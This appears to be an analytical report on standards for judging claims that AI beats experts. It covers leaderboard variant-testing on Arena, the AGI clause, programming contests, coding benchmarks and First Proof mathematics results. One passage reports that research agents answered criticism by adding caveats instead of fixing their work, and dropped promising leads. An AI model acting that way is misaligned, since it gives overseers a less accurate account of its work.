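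These results are mildly reassuring. OpenAI has the text of every problem in the lower tiers and the solutions to all but 53. With so few problems to compare against, the data are consistent with anything from a small disadvantage to an advantage of about 25 points on the problems whose solutions OpenAI had. Reliably detecting a 10-point advantage would take roughly 400 problems of each kind.

### Private tests on a public leaderboard

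On Chatbot Arena, now called Arena, users compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one, and the votes produce scores much like chess ratings. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (Singh, Nan and colleagues, 2025) found that Meta had tested 27 private variants there shortly before releasing its Llama 4 models. Companies could test several variants and publish only the best score.

To see how much this might help, Singh and colleagues submitted two identical copies of a model. One scored 1,052 and the other 1,069, with four other models between them. Arena correctly objected that the gap was ordinary noise because the confidence intervals overlapped, but a company that can choose its best score benefits from noise. The intervals were about 21 points either way, so if a company tested 27 identical variants, the best would score about 22 points too high on average.

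Arena also replied that any company may test several variants, and that the advantage disappears as new users vote. Singh and colleagues had simulated a gain of about 50 points from 20 variants, but Arena said the spread of scores in their simulation was arbitrary. It estimated a gain of about 11 points after 50 tests and 3,000 votes. By the Elo formula, 11 points would raise a model's expected score against an equal opponent from 50 percent to just under 52. Both sides had an interest in the dispute, and several of the critics disclosed that they worked at Cohere, which competes on the leaderboard.

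Fresh votes correct for luck, but they don't help if the variant on the leaderboard differs from the one customers get. An experimental version of Llama 4 Maverick reached second place, according to Digital Watch's *LMArena tightens rules after Llama 4 incident*. Meta had labeled it experimental, but many users assumed it was the public model. The public model turned out not to give the same expressive, emoji-filled answers. Arena published more than 2,000 of the comparisons to let people see the difference. Meta denied artificially boosting its scores, though its former chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, later admitted that the company had "fudged" the results, Forlini reports.

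Under its policy as of April 30, 2026, *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation*, Arena now marks a privately tested model's score as preliminary until enough people have voted on the released version. A company that wants an early listing has to confirm in writing that it will release the identical model. Arena also keeps a public list of retired models. But companies may still test several variants and withdraw them, and Arena shares those results only with the company. Singh and colleagues wanted every submitted score to be permanently public. A claim to outperform experts should meet that stricter standard, because if a company reports the best of 27 results, nobody can correct for that selection without knowing there were 27.

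### Who may declare

For several years, declaring AGI would have had financial consequences for OpenAI and Microsoft. *Tracking the history of the now-deceased OpenAI Microsoft AGI clause* (Willison, 2026) follows the arrangement from 2019, when OpenAI agreed to license only its "pre-AGI" technology. A later agreement reportedly counted AGI as achieved once OpenAI's systems could generate about $100 billion in profits. Profits are easy to measure but are poor evidence of skill, because a company can make large profits from a system that is worse than experts but much cheaper.

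In October 2025 OpenAI and Microsoft agreed that an independent expert panel would verify any declaration by OpenAI that it had achieved AGI. OpenAI would share revenue with Microsoft until the panel verified AGI, and Microsoft's rights to OpenAI's confidential research methods would end then or in 2030, whichever came first. OpenAI (2025) announced these terms without naming the panel's members or the test they would apply. The basic idea was sound, because the companies had opposing interests in the panel's decision, with OpenAI standing to gain if the panel verified AGI.

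The arrangement appears to be over. OpenAI (2026) announced on April 27 that under the amended agreement the payments continue through 2030 "independent of OpenAI's technology progress", and it did not mention a panel in the announcement. Willison concludes that the AGI clause is no longer in effect.

When OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra that September, its president, Greg Brockman, told reporters, "Welcome to the AGI era." He personally believed OpenAI had reached AGI but left users to decide, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). Asked whether this was a formal declaration, he said the term no longer triggered anything in a contract and called it a "mission concept or spiritual concept", according to a report quoted in Siegler's *OpenAI's AGI Eras Tour* (2026). ARC Prize, whose test supplied one of Astra's most impressive scores, wrote that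 it was not claiming the model was AGI. Later, the entrepreneurship professor who writes the newsletter One Useful Thing, and who had early access to Claude Fable 5.2, judged that model "almost" AGI. The professor defined AGI as being as good as most human experts at most intellectual tasks that people do on a computer.

Governments do not certify such claims either. The US review of new models is voluntary and explicitly grants no clearance, and Europe has no check before release (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI rolls out GPT-6 Astra, and Greg Brockman says AGI has arrived*).

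A declaration that hospitals or employers will act on should come from a body that gains nothing from either answer. Aguilera Briones compares a definition written by a company that profits from it to a safety standard written by the firm it regulates. The 2025 panel is a reasonable starting point if its members, funding and decision rule are public before it sees any results. Developers should supply access and be able to dispute errors, but not vote. A professional association should not decide alone, since its members' jobs may depend on the answer. The panel should publish any notable disagreement about what the results mean, as STREAM recommends for safety reports.

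### Forecasts and safety thresholds

Forecasters also need a rule for deciding when something has happened. In one expert survey that Aguilera Briones cites, respondents put the chance that unaided machines will do every task better and more cheaply than human workers by 2027 at 10 percent. That standard requires 100 percent coverage and adds a condition on cost, so it would not be met if people were still better or cheaper at a single task. It also doesn't specify a test or a judge, so two forecasters could look at the same evidence in 2027 and disagree about who was right. A better question would be whether two named evaluators will report coverage of at least 50 percent by a certain date. Forecasters can demand strong evidence because settling a question a year late does little harm.

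Developers have to apply safety thresholds on weaker evidence. OpenAI slowed Astra's release before it had shown that the model's hacking ability was at the Critical level. During testing, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws in Google's V8 browser engine, according to Business Standard's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra revives AGI debate as autonomy, cyber skills improve*. Finding two flaws is a good reason to restrict access to a system, but it cannot establish that the system is reliably better than the best human hackers.

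A simple calculation shows why the standards differ. Let p be the probability that the system has the capability, F the cost of acting if it does not, and M the cost of failing to act if it does. Acting has the lower expected cost when pM is greater than (1 − p)F, or:

p > F / (F + M)

If a false alarm would cost $10 million in delays and a missed danger would cost $1 billion, the developer should act once the probability of danger exceeds about 1 percent. If a hospital is deciding whether to stop having radiologists check a system's work, and stopping wrongly would do nine times as much harm as continuing unnecessarily, it should wait until it is at least 90 percent sure that the system is better.

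### A rule with three grades

The rule below is this reference's own proposal, not an established standard, and its numbers are illustrative.

| Grade | Evidence | Outside checking | What it can justify |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early sign | One striking result | The developer's report or published outputs | Safety precautions, and paying for an independent test |
| Replicated result | A lead found again on fresh tasks, with the lower confidence limit above the margin | At least one sealed test by an outsider | A public claim about the named task families, and trial use with human review |
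| Sustained superiority | Three fresh rounds over at least 12 months, with coverage of at least 50 percent, while challengers try to overturn the lead | Two independent evaluators | A public declaration about a substantial part of the field |

For the highest grade, a task family counts towards coverage if the system leads by the margin in at least two of the three rounds, including one conducted by each evaluator. The system's rate of serious errors must also be no higher than the experts'. A declaration about the whole field requires coverage of at least 80 percent.

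Requiring a lead in all three rounds would sound more rigorous, but it would reject many systems that really are better. Suppose that in each round a system whose true lead only equals the margin has a 5 percent chance of passing, and one with a clear lead has an 80 percent chance. One evaluator runs two of the rounds and the other runs one. If the rounds are independent, the chances for one task family are:

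| Requirement | True lead equal to the margin | Clear lead |
|---|---|---|
| Pass one round | 5% | 80% |
| Pass all three rounds | 0.01% | 51% |
| Pass at least two of three | 0.7% | 90% |
| Pass at least two, including one from each evaluator | 0.5% | 77% |

The second evaluator makes it harder for a good system to pass, but protects against mistakes that affect every round. If each evaluator has a one-in-ten chance of grading in a way that always favors the system, more rounds by the same evaluator will not reduce that chance. If both evaluators have to find that the system is ahead, and their mistakes are independent, the chance that both gradings always favor it is one in a hundred.

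The verdict can depend heavily on the chosen values. In the translation example, suppose that the margin is 5 points and the system makes serious errors no more often than the experts. One evaluator tests it at the start and after 12 months, and another tests it after six months. The system passes in technical manuals in all three rounds, far exceeding the margin each time. It passes in contracts in the first two rounds, with a lower confidence limit of 7 points, and in news only in the last round.

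| Rule | Coverage | Verdict after 12 months |
|---|---|---|
| The illustrative values | 55% | Sustained superiority in a substantial part of translation |
| A lead in all three rounds | 30% | Replicated result |
| A margin of 10 points | 30% | Replicated result |
| A minimum coverage of 60 percent | 55% | Replicated result |
| A minimum period of 18 months | 55% | Replicated result, until a later round |
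| Only two rounds, over six months | 55% | Sustained superiority, reached six months earlier |

A critic and a defender could each find a reasonable rule that supports their side, so the panel has to fix the values before the first round. It should also publish the results of each round so that others can apply their own values. Under every rule in the table, the system has a replicated lead in technical manuals but has not been shown to outperform the best translators at translation as a whole.

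Safety precautions should start at the first grade, and sometimes earlier, when a developer can't rule a capability out. Lifting them should take stronger evidence than imposing them did, such as a score below a "rule out" threshold set in advance, on a test where the testers tried hard to get the model's best performance. Because precautions start on such weak evidence, nobody should cite them as proof that a system outperforms experts. A developer that restricts a model should state whether it has demonstrated the dangerous capability or has only failed to rule it out.

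## Software: applying the standard

Software is one of the easier fields in which to test a claim of superiority, because a computer can run a program and check what it does. But software work varies so much that the best people at one task may not be the best at another. A programming contest champion, for example, may never have kept a bank's payment system running. This section therefore divides the field into six task families: contest problems, well-specified fixes, performance tuning, building large systems, review and maintenance, and deciding what to build. So far, AI systems have clearly beaten the best people in open competition only on contest problems.

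### Programming contests

In the International Collegiate Programming Contest (ICPC), university students compete in teams of three. At the World Finals in September 2025, 139 teams had five hours to solve 12 problems, according to SiliconANGLE's *OpenAI, Google reasoning models achieve gold-level scores in ICPC coding contest* (2025). The Decoder's *OpenAI outperforms humans and Google at the world's top collegiate programming contest* (2025) reports that OpenAI's system had the same five hours, sent its programs to an official judge and solved all 12. The best human team, from St. Petersburg State University, solved 11, according to *Google and OpenAI Models Outperform Humans at ICPC Coding Finals*. Google DeepMind (2025) reported that its Gemini 2.5 Deep Think solved ten, which would have put it second among the university teams. OpenAI's win was narrow, because GPT-5 solved 11 problems,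 as many as the winning students, and a separate experimental model solved the last one after nine submissions.

The AtCoder World Tour Finals in Japan bring together about a dozen of the world's best individual programmers. Problems in the algorithm division have exact answers. In the heuristic division, each contestant writes a program to find the best solution it can to a single open-ended problem. In 2025 the Polish programmer Przemysław Dębiak, known as Psyho, won the heuristic final, and OpenAI's model came second after leading for most of the ten-hour contest. Government Technology's *Can Humans Prevail Against AI in Coding Competitions* (2025) puts his margin at about 9.5 percent. heise online's *AI loses in coding duel* (2025) reports that he had once worked at OpenAI and had hardly slept for three days.

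A year later OpenAI won both divisions. The heuristic final lasted two days. Under the rules in AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Heuristic*, contestants could resubmit every five minutes without penalty, but the final ranking used new inputs, so nobody could win by fitting a program to the inputs used for the provisional scores. The organizers chose a problem designed to help humans, according to Understanding AI's *An OpenAI model crushed top human programmers at a world coding competition* (2026). Psyho told the newsletter he guessed that people would need at least a few more days to match the system's score, but stressed that this was hard to predict.

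AtCoder's *World Tour Finals 2026 Algorithm* lists the five problems in the algorithm final as worth 900, 900, 1,500, 2,500 and 2,500 points. OpenAI's system solved all of them, though it took about three hours on the fourth and longer on the fifth. The Decoder's *OpenAI's AI beats every human at AtCoder, a top competitive programming contest* (2026) reports that no human solved the third or the fifth.

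| Contest | Format | AI result | Best human result |
|---|---|---|---|
| AtCoder heuristic final, 2025 | One problem, 10 hours | OpenAI 2nd, 1.65 trillion points | 1st, 1.81 trillion points |
| ICPC World Finals, 2025 | 12 problems, 5 hours | OpenAI 12 solved, Google 10 | 11 solved |
| AtCoder heuristic final, 2026 | One problem, two days | OpenAI 1st | Well behind |
| AtCoder algorithm final, 2026 | Five problems, 7 hours | OpenAI 1st, 8,300 points | 4,300 points |

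The 2026 ICPC finals have not taken place yet. ICPC now lists them for April 4 to 9, 2027, in Dubai.

Like OpenAI, Sakana AI has had a win. Its *First AI Agent to Win a Competitive Optimization Programming Contest* describes an agent, built on several leading models, that beat all 804 human participants in one of AtCoder's regular heuristic contests, using about $1,300 of computing.

OpenAI sponsored the 2026 finals, which is a reason for some caution, but AtCoder ran them under published rules and offered a bonus of 600,000 yen to anyone who beat the AI and came first. The small number of contests is a bigger weakness. If OpenAI's systems were only as good as the best human and won half of their contests, they would win three in a row one time in eight. But even the best programmer probably wins fewer than half against a full field, and an entrant who wins a third would win three in a row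 about 4 percent of the time. So the lead is probably real, though this depends on the assumed third, and the three wins belong to a line of OpenAI systems rather than to one model. The system that won in 2026 was a model comparable to GPT-5.6, with a small harness that let it use more computing. A claim about cost would need the price of that computing.

### Fixes that pass the tests

SWE-bench, for several years the best-known coding benchmark, gives a model a real problem report from an open-source project and the project's code. The model writes a change, and the grader runs the project's tests on it. Many later benchmarks work the same way, including the popular one in which SemiAnalysis flagged nearly half the tasks as broken.

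Engineers have to meet a higher standard than passing the tests. METR asked project maintainers to review AI-written changes that had passed, and they rejected half for poor code quality or for breaking the project's conventions, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows* (2026). If a model passes the tests on 80 percent of tasks and maintainers would accept half of those changes, it has completed 40 percent of the tasks to a usable standard. The models in the study date from before April 2026, and current ones may write tidier code. Maintainers also reject many changes written by people, so showing that a model is better than good engineers requires comparing its rejection rate with theirs on changes that pass the same tests.

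*ScienceIDE* (2026) includes a harder set of 85 tasks, each a repair or addition to a scientific program of roughly 10,000 to 100,000 lines. Agents had an hour for each task. Claude Fable 5.1 completed 67.1 percent, Claude Opus 5 64.6 percent and GPT-6 Astra 63.1 percent. These scores are too close to rank the three, and the other twelve agents were well behind.

Neither benchmark can show that a model is better than the best engineers. The tasks in SWE-bench come from problems that somebody has already fixed, so the human score is 100 percent by construction. For a real comparison, strong engineers new to a project would try to fix the same newly reported problems as the model, and maintainers would review all the changes without knowing who wrote them.

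### Improving a working program

In the most impressive direct comparison with experts outside contests, from late 2026, Claude Opus 5.5 outperformed expert solutions on 86 of 100 scientific coding tasks, according to EconoTimes' *Claude Opus 5.5 Outperformed Expert Solutions* (2026). For each task, the model started from a working program and had up to 12 hours to edit or replace it, using development data to measure its progress. Hidden test cases determined the score, and the model won a task if it scored higher than the expert solution. GPT-6.1 Sol won 81 tasks, GLM-5.3 won 67 and Grok 4.7 won 61.

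Opus 5.5 won 86 of 100 tasks. The 95 percent confidence interval runs from about 78 to 92 percent, so luck cannot explain the result. The 86 wins include wins by any margin, and Opus 5.5 was more than five points ahead on 72 of the tasks. Its lead over GPT-6.1 Sol is not statistically significant. Even if it had won every task on which only one of the two succeeded, by five to nothing, two equally good models would produce a split that uneven one time in 16. Each model attempted each task only once, so its all-k reliability is unknown.

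The strength of this evidence depends most on the expert solutions, but EconoTimes does not report who wrote them or how long they took. If specialists worked on each one for months, 86 wins would be extraordinary. If a competent researcher wrote each one in an afternoon, the model beat code that nobody had tried hard to improve. If the solutions were public, the model may also have learned the experts' methods in training.

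The format probably favors the machine too. The program's goal and scoring method are already set, and the development data provide a score after every change. A model can keep trying variations for 12 hours, while the expert solution stays fixed. *Scaling Agentic Data for Long-Horizon Terminal Intelligence* (2026) gives some idea of how much persistence matters. It compares two models on four tasks in a similar format, also with a 12-hour limit. One model stopped early every time, once after only 12 minutes. The other, which had extra training on long tasks, used all 12 hours and scored between 8 and 27 points more, though the training may also have helped in other ways. To remove the machine's advantage, testers could give specialists the same starting programs, development data and 12 hours, and pay them according to their scores.

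Other results confirm that models are good at this kind of work, but don't compare them with top specialists. *Accelerate Bench* (2026) tests how much agents can speed up whole applications. Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Claude Opus 5.5 led the 16 agents, and each at least doubled the speed of 22 or more of the 32 programs. Sonnet scored 67.4 percent. Opus, usually the stronger model, scored 59.4 percent, partly because its developer's safety filters stopped three of its runs. It scored 65.6 percent on the other 29 tasks.

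Some of the speedups are large. The Decoder's *AI coding agents can modernize research software* covers eight projects in which OpenAI and academic partners used agents on scientific programs. One project combined 15 separate quality checks for genetic data into a single program, which cut the running time on a large dataset from more than 15 hours to 15 minutes. But small academic teams often write such tools without time to optimize them, so a first-rate performance engineer might have achieved much of the same improvement.

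### Longer tasks and larger systems

METR's time horizon is the most widely cited measure of how much software work a model can do. It is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that a model completes at a given success rate. METR records how long skilled people need for each task, has models attempt the same tasks, and fits a curve on which the chance of success falls as tasks get longer:

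success rate = 1 / (1 + (t/h)^β)

Here t is the time a task takes a person, h is the task length at which the model succeeds half of the time, and β determines how quickly the success rate falls as tasks get longer. In February 2026, METR estimated that Claude Opus 4.6 succeeds 50 percent of the time on tasks that take a person 14.5 hours and 80 percent of the time on tasks that take 63 minutes. These estimates imply a β of about 0.53, which predicts success on about 58 percent of eight-hour tasks and 37 percent of 40-hour tasks. If the curve also held for very short tasks, the model would reach 99 percent success only on those that take a person about nine seconds.

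These estimates are imprecise. By April the 50 percent figure for Opus 4.6 was about 12 hours, according to *AI Time Horizons Double Every Seven Months, METR Study Shows*. Metavert's *METR Benchmarking* (2026) lists about 4.9 hours for the older Claude Opus 4.5, with a 95 percent interval from 2.7 to 10.4 hours. When Metavert read METR's data on October 6, it had last been updated on May 8, before any of today's leading models were released. METR is also running out of hard tasks. The tasks used for its original estimates mostly took people eight hours or less, according to its *February 2026 Progress Report* (2026). METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) acknowledges that even the enlarged set has relatively few tasks that the latest models cannot do. When a model can do nearly all the tasks, its results on a handful of them can move the estimate by hours.

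The time horizon is a useful way to track progress, but it doesn't compare models with the best engineers. It uses human times only to establish how long each task is. emptysqua.re's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* explains that METR takes the geometric mean of the times of the people who succeeded. If three people finish a task in two, four and eight hours, it counts as a four-hour task. The figure stays the same if a fourth person tries and gives up, or if an outstanding engineer who didn't take part could have finished in one hour. So we can't tell from a 12-hour horizon whether the best engineers would succeed more or less often than the model on the same tasks.

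Direct evidence about large systems comes mostly from AI developers. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that an early tester used the model to complete a 680,000-line code migration in less than a day, which Anthropic says would have taken an engineering team weeks. Even if that estimate is several times too high, a team would still have been slower. The migration is a feat in the sense used earlier, because Anthropic chose the example and no engineers did the same migration for comparison.

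*Singularity-Bench* (2026) is closer to a proper test. It asks agents to build AI systems, which includes training models and running them efficiently, and compares the results with systems that people built. Opus 5.5 matched or surpassed some of those human baselines. The logs show that its engineering was sensible. For example, it started its main training run within 44 minutes and timed the run's final phase to finish before the deadline. The human-built systems are fixed references, like the expert solutions in the 100 scientific tasks, so their value as a baseline depends on who built them and how hard those people tried.

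In ProgramBench, agents have to rebuild 200 existing programs, from small text tools to a PHP compiler. They get a working copy of each program and its documentation, but no source code or internet access. SuanNi reports in *GPT‑5.5 Beats Claude on the Zero‑Score Programming Benchmark* that GPT-5.5, now an old model, achieved the first perfect pass. Rebuilding a program takes skill in design and coding, but agents can answer any question about what the new program should do by running the original.

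Clients are stricter judges. According to El País' *Cómo evaluar una IA para delegar tareas en empresas de software*, Claude Fable 5.2 met the standard on 41.25 percent of 240 real freelance projects in the Remote Labor Index in November 2026, while Opus 5.5 met it on 21.25 percent. The index includes design and data work as well as software. Fable 5.2 is approaching parity with ordinary freelancers, which is about 50 percent, but its 95 percent interval, about 35 to 47 percent, is still just below that level.

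### Maintenance and deciding what to build

Programs need maintenance for years after release. Engineers review each other's changes, update old components and keep the code simple enough for the next person to understand. The research-software projects included much of this work. In one, Claude Code and OpenAI's Codex took turns as developer and reviewer while moving about 10,000 lines of code to a different library. In another, an agent-built replacement for an old gene-mapping program gave the same result as the original on more than 99.8 percent of short yeast sequences.

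Across the eight projects, however, agents could not reliably judge whether their own work was scientifically correct, and people spent much of the time they saved checking it. METR's merge study gives similar evidence, since maintainers found faults in changes that had passed every test. Neither result compares a model with the best human reviewers. Testers could make this comparison by hiding known faults in a set of changes, then counting the faults each side finds and the false alarms it raises. A test of maintenance would take longer, because a bad design decision may cause no trouble until somebody has to change the program a year later.

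The evidence is weakest for deciding what to build. The closest published test concerns AI research rather than commercial software. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes how a Princeton-based group gave agents the main questions from two unpublished papers, six days, and thousands of dollars' worth of computing and model use. The researchers who wrote the original papers rejected both of the agents' papers. Some of the agents' proposed directions impressed them, but the agents had dropped these after trying them on poor or synthetic data. The agents left more than half of their model budget unspent and responded to criticism by adding caveats instead of changing their approach.

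Two papers are a very small sample, and the reviewers knew that AI had written the submissions and may have preferred their own approach. Still, Epoch AI saw similar failings in its research tasks, where models stuck with their first attempts. A product manager might reasonably expect the same from a model deciding which of forty customer requests to drop.

### The superhuman coder

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published one of the few operational definitions of superiority in software with its 2025 scenario *AI 2027*. The group defines a "superhuman coder" as an AI system that does the coding tasks in AI research, on average, 30 times as fast as the best engineer at the company running it. These tasks include programming an experiment but not choosing which one to run. The company must also be able to run 30 times as many copies of the system as it has research engineers,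 using 5 percent of its computing power.

This definition specifies a domain, a reference expert of very high ability, a margin and a budget, which are much of what a testable claim needs. It doesn't provide a list of tasks or a way to grade them, and its "on average" wording would allow a system that is extremely fast at most tasks but fails at the rest.

How much those failures matter depends on who has to finish the work. Suppose an agent does a share s of the tasks instantly and an engineer does the rest at the usual speed. If the tasks are equally long, the whole job goes 1/(1 − s) times as fast. TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks* (2026) reports internal OpenAI figures that give an idea of s. By October, agents completed 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and 35 percent of those that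 would take four to eight. They completed 25 percent of tasks that involved writing the software that runs models for users. The maximum speedup is about 1.33 at 25 percent and 1.85 at 46 percent. For a speedup of 30, the agent would have to complete about 97 percent of the work by itself.

Anthropic reached a similar verdict about Opus 5.5. Its *System Card* (2026) for the model describes it as "far from substituting" for the company's research scientists and engineers, and reports that AI has not caused a sustained doubling of the pace of development. METR (2026) separately examined the model's effect on AI research, using five tasks over ten business days, and Anthropic describes METR's findings as consistent with its own. The check was limited because Anthropic could review and edit METR's summary before METR approved the final text.

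These figures show that none of the systems they cover is a superhuman coder. Fable 5.2 is newer and did nearly twice as well as Opus 5.5 on the freelance projects, but it still failed more than half of them, so it is very unlikely to meet the definition. The success rates at OpenAI roughly doubled in seven months, so this conclusion could soon be out of date.

### The claim and the grades

The table below fills in the claim template twice. The middle column gives a claim that the contest results already support, and the last column gives one that would cover the profession. The numbers are again illustrative.

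| Part of the claim | Contest problems | Software engineering |
|---|---|---|
| System | OpenAI's line of reasoning models, with a small harness | One model version, with a stated reasoning setting and harness |
| Domain | Problems at leading international contests | All six task families, with weights that a professional body sets beforehand |
| Reference experts | Human finalists at AtCoder and the ICPC | Engineers whom their peers nominate as the best in each family |
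| Margin | Finishing ahead of every human entrant | 5 points in the share of work that blind reviewers accept |
| Time, tools and money | The contest's time limit, no internet and a published computing budget | The same code, tools and working days, with the cost of checking included |
| Human help | None after the start | None after the written brief |
| Result that defeats it | Human entrants win two of the next three finals | Coverage below 50 percent on the first full run |

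Under the three-grade rule, the families stand as follows in early December 2026.

| Task family | Best evidence of a lead over experts | Main weakness | Grade |
|---|---|---|---|
| Contest problems | First at the 2025 ICPC and in both 2026 AtCoder finals | Few contests, and several different systems | Replicated result |
| Well-specified fixes | None, though models complete about two-thirds of a hard set | No experts attempted the same new tasks | No grade |
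| Performance tuning | Opus 5.5 ahead on 86 of 100 tasks | Unknown effort behind the expert solutions | Early sign |
| Building large systems | A very fast migration, and wins over some human-built AI systems | Selected examples and fixed references | Early sign |
| Review and maintenance | None | Maintainers reject many changes that pass the tests | No grade |
| Deciding what to build | None | The agents lost the closest comparison | No grade |

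Contest problems only narrowly earn the second grade, and a panel that assumed a one-in-two chance of winning each contest would not award it. They can't earn the highest grade yet because all three wins came within less than a year. If OpenAI enters and wins in Dubai in April, its record will cover 19 months.

A lead in contests adds almost nothing to coverage of the profession, because employers rarely pay anyone to solve contest problems. Suppose a panel weights the families by hours worked and gives contest problems 1 percent, fixes 25, performance tuning 9, large systems 30, review and maintenance 25, and deciding what to build 10. The replicated lead would then cover 1 percent of the field. If sealed tests confirmed the early signs in both performance tuning and large systems, coverage would rise to 40 percent. To pass 50 percent, a system would also have to beat the best engineers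 at either fixes or review and maintenance, the two families where code quality matters most and where passing a test is the weakest evidence.

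## Mathematics: applying the standard

AI systems achieved more in mathematics in 2026 than in any other field. In October OpenAI published a model's results on hundreds of open problems, and in November a mathematician working with Claude proved the Riemann hypothesis. These results are all proofs or counterexamples, but mathematicians do other work too. Their research falls into five task families: finding proofs, checking them, exposition and citation, posing questions, and building theories. (To build a theory is to work out definitions and general results that make a whole class of problems easier.)

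The leading tests cover only some of this work. FrontierMath and First Proof measure how well a system solves problems that somebody else has chosen. Since October, First Proof has scored exposition and citation separately. Neither test measures how well a system finds mistakes in other people's proofs, and nobody has a good test for the last two families. Abouzaid, Srivastava and colleagues write in *First Proof Second Batch* (2026) that they have no concrete proposals for measuring how well AI produces conjectures, definitions or frameworks, although they consider that work at least as important as proving.

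### First Proof's three rounds

First Proof is a nonprofit project run by mathematicians. Its problems come from researchers who have solved them in their own work but not yet published the solutions. A system therefore can't look up the answer, and the organizers know that a fairly short proof exists.

The first round, in February 2026, was informal. The organizers posted ten problems online and gave AI companies and the public a week. Moskowitz reports in *First Proof's second batch of math problems test AI* that the systems together solved at least six, but some solutions were nearly impossible to check, and it was often unclear how much a person had helped. OpenAI acknowledged that for some problems, people had selected the best of a few attempts to submit. The round was good evidence of what AI could do with expert help, but not of how often it succeeds alone.

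In June the organizers ran the systems themselves, for 24 hours each and with no human help. They accepted only publicly available systems. Contributors promised not to work for AI companies during the project, and in April they tried their problems on several public models, with a limit of 30 minutes. Those models solved none of the ten problems that First Proof went on to use. The organizers dropped only two candidate problems at this stage, in both cases because the answer followed quickly from published work, so any slant against AI from this screening was probably small.

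Thirty specialists then graded 39 solutions without knowing which system had written them. A solution passed if it was essentially flawless or needed only minor revisions. Revisions counted as minor if the referee would trust another specialist to fix the errors without a second review. Bad writing or missing citations could not make a correct solution fail.

In October the referees also gave negative marks for wrong answers, to encourage systems to leave a problem blank rather than guess. If a correct answer earned one point and a wrong one lost one point, for example, answering would raise a system's expected score only when it was more likely to be right than wrong. First Proof's *Third Batch Benchmark* (2026) reports that Siege, a harness from Anthropic, left some problems blank.

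| | February | June | October |
|---|---|---|---|
| Longest human proof | 5 pages | 8 pages | 12 pages |
| Who ran the systems | The entrants | First Proof | First Proof |
| Grading | Open online discussion | Blind referees | Blind referees, with negative marks |
| Problems that at least one system solved | At least 6 | 7 | 10 |
| ProofCouncil | Did not exist in this form | 7 solved, $3,200 | 9 solved, $1,888 |
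| OpenAI's model on its own | No formal grade | 5 solved, $117 | 7 solved, $36 |

ProofCouncil, a harness built by an academic team, combines models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. The June scores in the table are derived from the October scores, because First Proof (2026) reported that both systems solved two more problems in October than in June. *Humans outperform AI at this highly rigorous mathematics test* (Castelvecchi, 2026) gave the top June score as six.

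A system with a constant success rate of 80 percent would gain at least two problems between rounds about one time in five, so the scores alone are weak evidence of progress. The two gains also aren't independent, because ProofCouncil relies partly on GPT-6 Astra, the OpenAI model in the October round. But both systems had newer models by October, and the limit on the length of the human proofs had risen by half, so the systems probably did improve. ProofCouncil solved two more problems than Astra, at a cost of about $926 each, compared with about $5 for each of Astra's seven solutions.

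The writing was weaker than the mathematics. In June, several solutions to a problem about paper Möbius bands reused phrasing, terms and labels from the problem author's earlier paper without citing it. In October, the referees found adequate citations in only four of Astra's ten solutions and seven of ProofCouncil's. A third of ProofCouncil's solutions got negative average scores for exposition. Abouzaid, one of the organizers, told Moskowitz that a main finding of the June round was that the solutions are hard to check. Referees noticed that the systems explained routine steps in great detail but passed quickly over the hardest ones.

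### The missing human arm

No group of people took the June test, although Castelvecchi's headline was that humans had outperformed AI. The human score was automatically ten out of ten, since a problem qualified only if its author had solved it. The authors also chose their own problems and had no 24-hour limit. Larry Guth spent about a third of his working time for two weeks on his geometry problem, and no system made substantial progress on it. Three mathematicians needed four to five weeks to solve a problem about random processes, and one system solved it within a day by a new method that impressed the referees. Neither case shows how another specialist would have done on the same problem.

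To find out, First Proof could recruit specialists who had never seen the problems. The time limit would largely determine the result. Few people could solve such problems in 24 hours, so that limit would give the machines a large lead. Four weeks would be closer to how mathematicians work. If three specialists worked on each of ten problems for four 40-hour weeks, paying them the $119 an hour that Jaffe and Sherburn paid their AI researchers would cost about $571,000.

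If a system solves 90 percent of the problems and the best specialists solve 50 percent in the time allowed, then by the formula given earlier, confirming a lead of more than 5 points would take about 22 problems, or slightly more than two rounds of First Proof. If the specialists solve 80 percent, the same test would take about 785 problems. First Proof could therefore confirm a very large lead within a year or so, but it is far too small to confirm a modest one.

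### FrontierMath at its ceiling

Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, and its problems can take experts weeks. The best score was about 5 percent when the tier launched in July 2025, according to QbitAI's "The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!" (September 2026). GPT-5 Pro reached 13 percent that autumn, as Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4* reported. GPT-5.2 Pro reached 31 percent in January, according to Epoch AI's *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*, and GPT-5.4 Pro scored 38 percent in the spring. In September OpenAI reported 97.6 percent for GPT-6 Astra, which is 40 of the 41 private problems.

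Changes to the test may explain part of the jump in scores after the spring. In June, Epoch AI corrected 12 of the original 50 problems and removed seven. If the answers to all 19 had been wrong, a perfect system would have scored 62 percent on the old version. The older models may have been better than their scores suggested, but faulty problems can explain at most part of the rise from 5 percent to 97.6 percent.

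Besides having reached its ceiling, Tier 4 never compared AI systems with specialists working on the same problems. The model submits a short program that returns the answer, usually a number or formula, and the grader checks only that. A model that correctly guesses the answer from a pattern gets the same credit as one that could prove it. And every problem has a known answer, so the test does not cover work on questions that nobody has managed to settle. (OpenAI's funding of the benchmark matters less here than these limits, which would apply whoever had paid for it.)

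FrontierMath Erdős does cover such questions, and the model that almost completed Tier 4 solved only two of its 68 problems in the standard run mentioned earlier. Epoch AI's *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) also describes less systematic attempts with larger budgets. These brought the total to five problems, at a cost of more than $220,000, compared with about $20,000 for the standard run. Astra solved one problem in all six attempts, another in all four, and the other three in only some attempts. It solved none of the remaining 63 problems in 172 attempts. Trying again helped a little, but most of the problems were beyond the model in that setup.

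The score of 3 percent may understate Astra's ability, because the model had to write its proofs in Lean. An earlier OpenAI model's solution to a famous Erdős problem took 18 pages in ordinary mathematical writing and 1.2 million lines in Lean, mainly because Lean's library lacked a deep theorem that the paper could cite. A model might find a proof but reach its spending limit before it finishes translating the proof into Lean.

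### OpenAI's 722 manuscripts

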